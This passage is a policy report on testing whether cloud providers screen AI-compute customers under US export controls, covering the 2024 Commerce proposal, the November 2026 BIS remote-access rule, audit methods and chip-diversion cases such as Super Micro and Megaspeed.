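# Testing Whether Cloud Providers Screen Their Customers: Test Purchases, Red-Team Applications and Audits

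## What cloud providers must check about their customers, and why the checks need testing

Cloud providers rent out computers that customers use over the internet. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage or networks and runs its own software on them, while the provider maintains the machines. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use IaaS heavily because training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and renting them is often quicker than buying and housing them. Customer screening, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), means that a provider checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants, both before and during the service.

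Governments came to care about this screening largely because of export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. They covered chips that changed hands or crossed a border, so for some years it appeared that a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could lawfully rent time on them elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as demand in China fell, and new data centres in those countries sold the computing power back into China.

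In October 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed adapting banks' customer checks for cloud computing. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they argued that the US government should require providers to identify customers above some threshold of computing power, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. They favored this approach partly because it allows more precise control than chip sales do. A seller loses control of a chip once it ships, whereas a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and can cut off access at any time. They wanted the threshold to cover only developers of the most capable models and to change as the technology advanced. The scheme depends on providers knowing who their customers really are.

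### What a provider can find out

How much a provider can know about its customers depends on what kind of seller it is. The very large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) sell small amounts to almost anyone with a payment card and large amounts through sales staff and negotiated contracts. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match owners of spare GPUs with renters, often for a few hours. Resellers buy capacity from other providers and sell it under their own name. Each additional party puts the firm that holds the chips one step further from the person using them.

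At sign-up a provider can ask for a name, an address and, from a company, proof of registration. It can also ask what the computing power is for and who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. It can see how the customer pays and how much they have ordered. Some of these facts are easier to fake than others. Proof of registration shows that a company exists, but a front company (a legally registered firm that hides the party it acts for) has it too. Providers usually rely on what the customer declares about ownership, checked against registries that vary widely in quality. The stated use is only what the customer writes on a form. The quantity is the hardest to fake, since somebody who needs a thousand GPUs for three months has to order them from someone, though they can split the order across several names or sellers.

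Once the service is running, the provider also sees the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, how much it uses and whether its payments start to come from somewhere new. These signals help against careless evaders, but a customer can easily disguise its login address by routing traffic through a third country. Providers also generally do not read what customers run on rented machines, so a provider can usually tell that a customer kept 800 GPUs busy for a month, but not for whom.

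### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) put most of these checks into a proposed rule for sections 7.300 to 7.310 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised, so it is not binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The proposal is still useful because it describes what a cloud provider's screening should contain in far more detail than the rule now in force.

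Every US provider of IaaS would have to maintain a written Customer Identification Program. The programme starts with a sorting step. If the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents, American companies, people located in the country), the other duties fall away for that account. For everybody else the provider must collect, before it opens the account:

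- the full legal or business name, the address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country of incorporation and the beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, down to card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers;
- an email address, a telephone number, and the internet addresses used for access, with dates and times.

The provider must then verify the identity through documents, other methods or both. It must also have a procedure for customers it cannot verify, covering when to refuse them, when to give them a restricted account while it keeps trying, and when to close the account. It must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Trial offers, virtual machines and whole rented servers all count as IaaS.

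A customer could get around this design in two ways. The easier is to pass as American at the step that sorts US customers from foreign ones. Commerce asks for "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claim to be US persons, but it lets providers decide what that means. The other is to avoid declaring a beneficial owner, defined as an individual who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 per cent. A company owned equally by five partners, none of whom admits to being in control, would have no owner to declare.

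A US provider must make sure that each of its foreign resellers runs an equivalent programme. If the provider knows that a reseller has not fixed the problems it found, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

Commerce would supervise this mainly through paperwork. Each year the provider certifies that it has reviewed and updated its programme, describes its verification tools, reports how many foreign customers' accounts it has not verified, and attests that the programme meets the standard. Under section 7.305, Commerce can demand a copy of the written programme, which the provider must supply within ten calendar days. Commerce can also assess compliance, yearly or whenever it thinks the risk warrants an assessment, follow up on those assessments, and request an audit of the provider's processes. It can then recommend remedies or open a review of the provider's transactions. Section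 7.305 does not mention test applicants, but it allows Commerce to consider any information "otherwise obtained by or made available to the Department", which is broad enough to include the results of such a test.

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity programme, the certification and the compliance assessments if the provider ran a good enough programme for deterring abuse of its services. The provider would first describe its deterrence programme in writing, and Commerce could ask for more information. Commerce would then consult the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, among others, and judge whether the programme's ability to detect warning signs was "sufficiently robust". The procedure does not require anyone to test the programme before Commerce decides.

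### The remote access rule of November 2026

The binding rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It was published as an interim final rule on 19 November 2026 and took effect that day, before public comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule is a control on chips. Under the new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability.

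Total processing performance (TPP) measures a single chip. It is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The doubling counts each multiplication and addition separately. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, doubling included, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review puts the 12 million threshold at 758 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,832, rounded up), or 95 servers of eight. With the newer B200, it takes 334 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

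The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS has not clearly settled whether an operator must add separate restricted customers together. A restricted company that rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators may stay under the threshold at both.

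The duty to screen customers comes from a note to the section. To show that it lacked knowledge, an exporter must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own KYC checks, according to the note as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a restricted country. The note sets no 25 per cent threshold, and Holland & Knight read it as covering control as well as ownership. If the data centre refuses or is unable to supply the information, BIS treats this as a warning sign, and the exporter is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the matter before going ahead.

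The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips lawfully and later begins serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing such service must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the rule also covers computing power for an unrestricted customer that is training models for a restricted one. The operator then needs information about its customers' customers, which its contracts may give it no right to request.

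As the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) interprets the rules, suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks, and must tell recipients that a later change to the restricted use will need a licence. The general record-keeping rules in the export regulations already require companies to keep export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Under this arrangement, the first party to judge a data centre's screening is the company selling it chips. That company has a reason to be careful because it is responsible for a bad sale, but it also wants the sale, and BIS initially leaves it to the seller to interpret "sufficient information".

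This is a marked change of position for BIS, which advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By May 2025 it was telling companies to treat training AI models for Chinese firms through IaaS providers as a warning sign. Lawyers now dispute whether BIS has the authority to issue the new rule.

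The text of BIS's section 744.24 also does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States, the National Law Review observes, because the section concerns exports and transfers abroad. The 2024 proposal would have applied there, but it is not in force.

In January 2026 BIS also made screening a condition for licensing certain chip exports to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from accessing them remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would help a government count chips but would not do much to show who rents them. The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but the developer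 of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the authorities, and the firm that rented out the chips does not have to.

### Why a certificate is not enough

If the 2024 proposal were in force and a provider filed a flawless certificate, Commerce would know that the provider has a written procedure, which tools it uses and how many foreign customers it has failed to verify. Commerce would not know how many customers the provider had verified wrongly, because a front company that passed the checks would appear in the provider's records as a verified customer with a complete file. The number of unverified customers is also hard to interpret, since a low figure could result from honest customers or from checks that accept anybody.

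The 2026 rule has the same weakness at the level of the chip supplier. A supplier that collects a data centre's KYC procedures has a description of the checks and perhaps some results. If a customer has fooled the data centre, the supplier will unknowingly pass the mistake on.

Testing whether screening works requires cases where the right answer is known independently of the provider. The provider can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which approves an applicant who should have been refused or referred for further checks, and a false refusal, which turns away or delays a legitimate customer. False refusals matter because any provider can eliminate false acceptances by refusing everyone, and a supervisor who measures only false acceptances will push providers in that direction. Supervisors in banking, retail and other trades have four main ways of testing, which differ in how much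 the provider knows about the test and how hard the tester tries to get through.

A compliance audit is an open review of a provider's written procedures, records and past decisions against a standard. The auditor might sample fifty accounts and check each file for the ownership declaration that the procedure requires. Audits are good at finding steps that staff skipped, but much weaker against a well-made deception, because the deceiver supplied every document the auditor will look for.

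In a proficiency test, the provider also knows it is being tested. The tester supplies a set of cases, say a hundred invented company files of which twenty conceal a restricted owner, and the provider runs them through its system and receives a score. Because the tester knows the right answers, it can directly measure how often the provider misses a restricted owner and how often it flags a legitimate company. However, staff who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, and the files contain only the tricks the tester thought of.

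In a test purchase, or mystery shop, an ordinary-looking applicant whom the provider should refuse or question tries to buy, and the tester records what the provider does. Checks on shops that sell tobacco are a familiar example. The provider isn't told it is being tested, so the method measures everyday behaviour, including whether anyone reads the application form. No regulator is publicly known to make test purchases from cloud providers, so any estimate of how well the method would work has to rely on evidence from other trades.

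A red-team application is also covert, but the applicant imitates a determined evader. The tester might register a company abroad, appoint a director with no visible tie to the restricted party, put up a plausible website, and order a modest number of GPUs before asking for more. This method comes closest to the threat that worries export-control officials. Each attempt takes months and is expensive, so a regulator could afford only a few. That would be enough to prove that the checks can be evaded, but would give little evidence of how often people evade them.

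## Auditing records and procedures

An auditor of customer screening starts from decisions that the provider's staff or software have already made. For each approved customer, the auditor checks whether the approval followed the provider's own rules and whether a careful person with the same facts would have approved the customer. The answers can differ, because a provider can follow its procedure exactly and still approve a front company, or skip half the steps when approving a legitimate customer such as a university.

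Cloud computing has no standard routine for such audits yet. The sequence below is the one financial auditors generally use to test a company's internal controls, adapted to a firm that rents out GPUs.

### From the standard to the second visit

The auditor first needs a specific standard, because "adequate screening" is too vague to check a file against. For a data centre abroad that buys American chips, the nearest binding text is the note to section 744.24, but it doesn't specify which records would prove who owns or controls a customer. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal makes a better checklist because an auditor can turn each requirement into a yes-or-no question. It would have required the provider to keep the customer's details, a copy or description of every document it relied on, the methods and results of any other verification, and an account of how it resolved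 any substantive discrepancy. The provider's procedures would also have had to require customers to report new beneficial owners.

Next the auditor reads the provider's written procedures against the standard, looking for missing steps and for steps that depend on the wrong person's judgement. A procedure that requires ownership checks only for "high-risk" customers is weak if the sales team decides who is high-risk. The auditor should also watch someone open an account, since the software may let a customer start renting before the check has finished, even if the written procedures forbid it.

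The auditor then samples customer accounts. At a hypothetical provider with 1,200 business accounts, the auditor might draw 60 at random and pick another 40 that look risky because the customer is a reseller, placed a large order within weeks of registering the company, or started paying from a new country, or because a manager overruled a warning. The auditor can use the random accounts to make an estimate for the whole provider. The risky accounts are more likely to reveal problems, but they cannot support an estimate because the auditor chose them for their risk.

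For each account, the auditor redoes the check from the raw file before looking at the provider's conclusion. Because copies in the file are not enough, the auditor pulls a fresh extract from the company registry, runs the names against the current restricted-party lists, and compares the stated business with what the company visibly does.

Suppose one of the 40 accounts belongs to a Singapore company that rents 256 H100s for film rendering. Its file is complete, with a registry extract, a declaration naming two Singaporean shareholders with half the shares each, and a clean result from the list check. The auditor's new extract confirms the shareholders but also records that the company has pledged all its assets to a lender. The lender's parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen, and the provider's form had no question about lenders.

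The auditor next examines exceptions and overrides. Most screening systems raise alerts that a person has to clear, and the log of who cleared each alert, how quickly and for what reason is often the provider's most revealing document. In the example, the software had flagged one director's previous employer, and a sales manager closed the alert after four minutes with the words "known customer". The auditor then interviews the sales manager and, separately, the junior analyst who raised the query. In interviews, auditors learn things that nobody writes down, such as a quarterly target that makes everyone reluctant to hold up a large order.

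Finally, the auditor checks the customer list against records that other parts of the company keep for their own purposes. Billing data show what each account paid for, and cluster-allocation logs, which the scheduling software writes automatically, show which GPUs ran for which account and when. Here the auditor finds three more accounts, each with 256 H100s, that opened under other names within six weeks of the first account and asked the provider to connect their private networks to that account's. Each account comes to about 4 million TPP. Together, the four come to 1,024 × 15,832, or about 16 million, which is over the 12 million threshold in the BIS rule. The provider therefore had reason to question these customers and didn't, although the auditor has not shown that a restricted company controls them.

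Suppose 3 of the 60 randomly chosen accounts fail the re-check. The best estimate is that 5 per cent of all accounts would fail, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 per cent, or 12 to 167 accounts. Random sampling is also poor at finding rare cases. If six of the 1,200 customers are front companies, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about 26 per cent, and the auditor would still have to see through its paperwork.

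A real audit of export licences has the same limits. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2024) statistically selected 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that officials approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none of the approvals broke the regulations. That is reassuring, but if 3.9 per cent of the approvals, nearly 700, had been wrong, a simple random sample of 76 would still have contained no wrong approvals one time in twenty. The inspector general was also judging whether officials had decided properly on the papers in front of them, so an application containing false information could still count as properly approved.

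The audit report should list missing paperwork separately from wrong decisions, since a provider can fix missing paperwork in an afternoon. It should also state how the auditor chose the sample. A follow-up audit, perhaps six months later, must use a new sample, because the provider will have corrected the files in the old one.

### Two audits designed for BIS

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe ten methods BIS could use. They think the methods could be running within about a year. Two of them directly concern customer screening.

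They call the first a "KYC compliance audit". It checks that a company selling chips has carried out the customer checks in BIS's guidance and has not "self-blinded", meaning deliberately avoided knowledge, for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing what the chips are for. Customers would need a report if they met a trigger, such as buying more than a set number of restricted chips in twelve months. An accredited auditor, or an accredited software platform that searches ownership data, would write the report in a standard machine-readable format. It would cover the customer's owners and affiliates, the sites and intended use, the results of list checks, any warning signs and how the seller resolved them, and an overall risk grade.

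The seller uploads the report to a BIS website. Software compares the uploads with export licences and shipment records and flags any customer who crossed the threshold without a report. BIS officers read all the high-risk cases and decide whether to go further. Avellar and Grunewald include the comparison with shipment records because a seller who wants to avoid scrutiny can fail to report a customer.

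That answer depends on the government having its own record of the shipments. It has no equivalent for cloud computing, because the provider is usually the only party that records who rented what. An auditor can still make a cruder check by comparing the provider's capacity with its recorded use. A provider with 4,000 GPUs has 8.64 million GPU-hours to sell in a 90-day quarter. If billing records cover 5.1 million and the provider attributes 1.2 million to idle time and repairs, 2.34 million hours are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 1,080 GPUs running continuously for unrecorded customers. Power consumption would help test the claim about idle time.

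The second method, the "compute provisioning audit", applies to cloud providers. It measures how much computing each customer has used, from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. The formula is:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI training, and accelerators are GPUs or similar chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieved. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who runs 800 of them for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 50 per cent utilisation therefore uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

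Utilisation is the uncertain number in this formula. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that cannot measure it use a default assumption or infer it from power use. At 30 per cent utilisation instead of 50, the same customer's total falls to about 6 × 10²³. Utilisation doesn't matter for the BIS rule of November 2026, because TPP measures the capacity a customer can reach, not the work it does. Those 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold even if they sit idle. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same distinction, saying that total compute suits limits on training runs and computing power suits caps on what a provider may supply. They published before the November rule, when BIS did not yet regulate cloud access directly, and were considering limits that BIS might set later.

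In this second audit, the provider itself collects the logs, applies the formula, adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against billed hours. Twice a year it sends a report to BIS or to accredited auditors. Unless someone goes back to the raw logs, this is closer to self-reporting than to an audit. A customer can also split its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information about customers, as American banks are allowed to do when they suspect money laundering.

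Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could find ways around them. They rate on-site inspections of chips "high". They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business "low", because a moderately resourced evader acting alone could defeat it. The evaders they considered were state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to resell. They present the ratings as their own judgement and did not test any of the methods, so "medium" does not correspond to a percentage of front companies caught.

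### Who would do the auditing

BIS could not do much of this with its own staff. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, reports that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product. The Commerce inspector general found that BIS has no programme for checking whether companies' internal controls work, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

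Aarne and Grunewald propose private auditors instead. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to carry it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and new specialists could compete for the work. BIS could make the audit a condition of a licence, or exempt importers who hire an auditor from needing a licence. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could set up the scheme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it.

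The scheme relies mainly on surprise visits, in which an inspector counts the servers at a data centre and picks a few at random for closer examination. Aarne and Grunewald calculate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors go more often to sites with more chips. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips. That is 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price and about $3,000 a visit. The detection estimate depends heavily on chips being concentrated in large sites. If inspectors spread their visits in proportion to chips, a site with 1,000 chips would be inspected about once every fourteen months.

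Such a visit would confirm that the chips are where they should be, but not who is using them. If a restricted company rents computing power over the internet, the inspector will still find every server in its rack with the right serial number. An accredited auditor would also have to examine customer files and allocation logs, and the $3,000 would not cover that.

American banks have had to arrange similar audits for two decades. The Bank Secrecy Act, as Congress amended it in 2001, requires a bank's anti-money-laundering programme to include "an independent audit function to test programs", alongside internal controls, a compliance officer and staff training. Internal auditors or an outside firm can do the testing, so long as the testers don't run the controls they are testing. Federal bank examiners use a manual that suggests testing every twelve to eighteen months, depending on the bank's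 risk, and they expect the testers to report to the board or a board committee. The testers check whether the written procedures fit the bank's risks, then trace a sample of real customers and transactions through them.

Government examiners then read the testers' report and working papers and decide how far to trust them. If the independent test looks inadequate, they can pull their own sample of accounts. Independent testing would be easy to copy for cloud providers. Government examination would need a supervisor with examiners, and Commerce's 2024 proposal would only have let the department assess providers and request audits (section 7.305).

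### Staged evidence

Every method described so far relies on records or objects supplied by the audited party or its customer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), on audits of export compliance, makes this point about end-use certificates, in which a buyer promises not to pass the goods on. The certificate is the buyer's own statement, and a buyer who plans to divert the goods will readily sign one.

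In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York opened a criminal case alleging deception on a far larger scale. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to pose as the final user and buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, while many of the servers went on to China. The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer, and the men are its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that the men deceived it.

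Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and they put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to NonProArchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

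According to the indictment, when the manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, the auditors inspected a warehouse stocked with "dummy" servers, which were nonworking physical replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of them. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and were recorded by surveillance cameras. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

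Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that his trial was set for 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive. Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against the other two.

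If the account is right, the deception relied on evidence that the buyer controlled, and an auditor could have checked much of it independently. The landlord could have confirmed or denied the leases. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors do this, examine the stickers for tampering, and check the people they meet against names submitted in advance. A genuine chip can also prove its identity cryptographically once it has power. An auditor of Super Micro could have examined the company's own log of holds, which named the people who pressed for their removal.

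Cloud customers can stage evidence more cheaply than by setting up dummy servers, because all they need is a registered company with a website, a director and a bank account. The same remedy applies, so the auditor should get the registry extract directly from the registry and confirm the office lease with the landlord. If a large customer claims to render films for another firm, a ten-minute call to that firm might establish whether the claim is true.

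### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can be lenient without committing a crime. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, both know that the auditor may lose the client by reporting too many problems.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of the plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some of these plants soon after the audit, and in the second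 year the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The other 240 plants kept the existing system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

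The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fixed fee or the repeat visits. It also tested audits of chimneys, which a second team can check by taking its own measurement. Audits of customer screening can be harder to check, because two competent auditors can disagree about whether a lender controls a company. Still, a finding this large in a randomised trial makes it hard to defend a scheme in which the audited firm chooses its auditor.

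Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, at least in outline, has this weakness, because importers hire the auditors, who compete for their business. BIS accreditation and the threat of penalties give auditors some reason to be strict, but the penalties are for failing to carry out the audit plan, and an auditor can visit every site on schedule and still ignore violations. The Gujarat remedy would be simple to add. BIS could collect a levy from importers or cloud providers, assign auditors at random from its accredited list, pay them a set fee and have a second auditor redo a random share of the files. If a regulator had placed test customers with a provider, the sample could include their files too, since the regulator would already know what an auditor should find in them.

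It may also help if the auditor works for whoever relies on the result. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations. Similarly, a chipmaker's own staff might audit a data centre more strictly than a firm the data centre had hired. But finding violations loses a chipmaker a customer, whereas it protects a clothing brand's reputation. Super Micro's compliance team, which was also in-house, allegedly had to contend with a co-founder of the company.

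### Ownership and later use

Despite these weaknesses, an auditor can ask who owns a provider's existing customers and what they have done since they joined, whereas a test applicant learns only how the provider treats one newcomer. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium has compared audits with stress tests for DNA synthesis companies. Several cases that came to a head in November 2026 concern customers' ownership and conduct, although they involve Nvidia's checks on the firms that buy its chips, one step up the supply chain from a cloud provider's checks on renters.

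Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov recounts a New York Times investigation that traced Megaspeed to a Singapore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. A competent ownership check would at least have raised the question of whether it did.

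Megaspeed's borrowing is harder to spot. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Corporate filings disclosed the lender's claim on those assets, but a form that covers only shareholders would miss it. The auditor's job is to make sure that someone asks lawyers whether such a claim amounts to "control" under the November rule.

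According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the investigation began in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month. The timing suggests that the request prompted Nvidia's decision. If so, the request had more effect in a month than the investigation had the year before. Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous".

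In the same week, CBS News reported on two California companies that buy Nvidia's best chips. One is RiCloud AI of San Jose, whose parent company is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was founded. It later agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

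Neither fact is evidence of an offence, and a whisky importer may have good reasons to go into computing. But an auditor could easily find both. Software can calculate the time between a company's founding and its approval for every account instead of a sample. Comparing declared use with line of business would flag the whisky importer. Avellar and Grunewald rate that comparison "low" because a careful front company would choose a more plausible trade, but many customers may not be that careful.

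The other company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur Systems. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* reports that court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of a firm in China's Inspur group. Commerce put Inspur Group and several related companies on the Entity List in March 2023, and the Californian subsidiary, which is not on the list, later changed its name. Searching the list for "Aivres" today finds no match, but an auditor who also looks up former names and parent companies will find the link to Inspur Group.

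Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including about $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The recipients reportedly included Megaspeed and the Malaysian operator Aolani, both of which provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. As IBTimes UK notes, these records do not establish that anyone illegally transferred restricted chips to China. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* relays the claim that 32 server racks Aivres had bought from Nvidia reached a Chinese AI firm through an Indonesian company.

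Yeni Şafak's *Chinese-owned firms in US buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips* reports that the CBS investigation drew on filings and ownership records, with help from C4ADS, a non-profit that specialises in such research. Other investigators could in principle have reached the same findings earlier, with several weeks' work on each company. No provider will do that for every customer, which is a reason to spend the time on the largest accounts.

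An auditor has the clearest advantage over a test applicant in checking how a provider handles customers after approval. A customer may start with a truthful application and 16 GPUs, then grow to 1,000 over the following year while its logins move to another country and it gains a new shareholder. A tester who rents a few machines for two weeks won't get to see how the provider responds to such changes. An auditor can read the allocation logs and payment records for the whole year and ask when, if ever, the provider reviewed the customer again.

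However, the logs cover only the provider's direct customers. When a customer is a reseller, or a cloud company such as Megaspeed with clients of its own, that firm holds the files on those clients, often in another country. The auditor can demand the files only if the contract between the two firms allows an audit, so a regulator that wants to trace computing power to its end users would have to require an audit clause before the chips ship.

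## How a test application to a cloud provider would work

A regulator running a covert test invents the applicant's story, so, unlike an auditor, it knows from the start how the provider should respond. No regulator is publicly known to have written a procedure for testing cloud providers this way. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted more generally in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments writing rules for AI had not developed practical ways to do spot checks.

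The closest thing to a manual for test applications comes from banking. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank regulators, has published a methodological guide to mystery shopping that divides the work into seven steps, from defining the goal to following up the findings (EBA 2021). Some of the steps need changing, because the guide is mainly about whether bank staff explain a product properly to a customer, while a cloud regulator would want to know whether staff question the customer.

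### One test from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a GPU cloud provider finds out who controls its customers. The regulator first chooses a rule that a tester can check whether the provider follows. One such rule would require the provider to establish, before giving access, whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. This is specific enough to test because the tester can see whether the provider looks into ownership.

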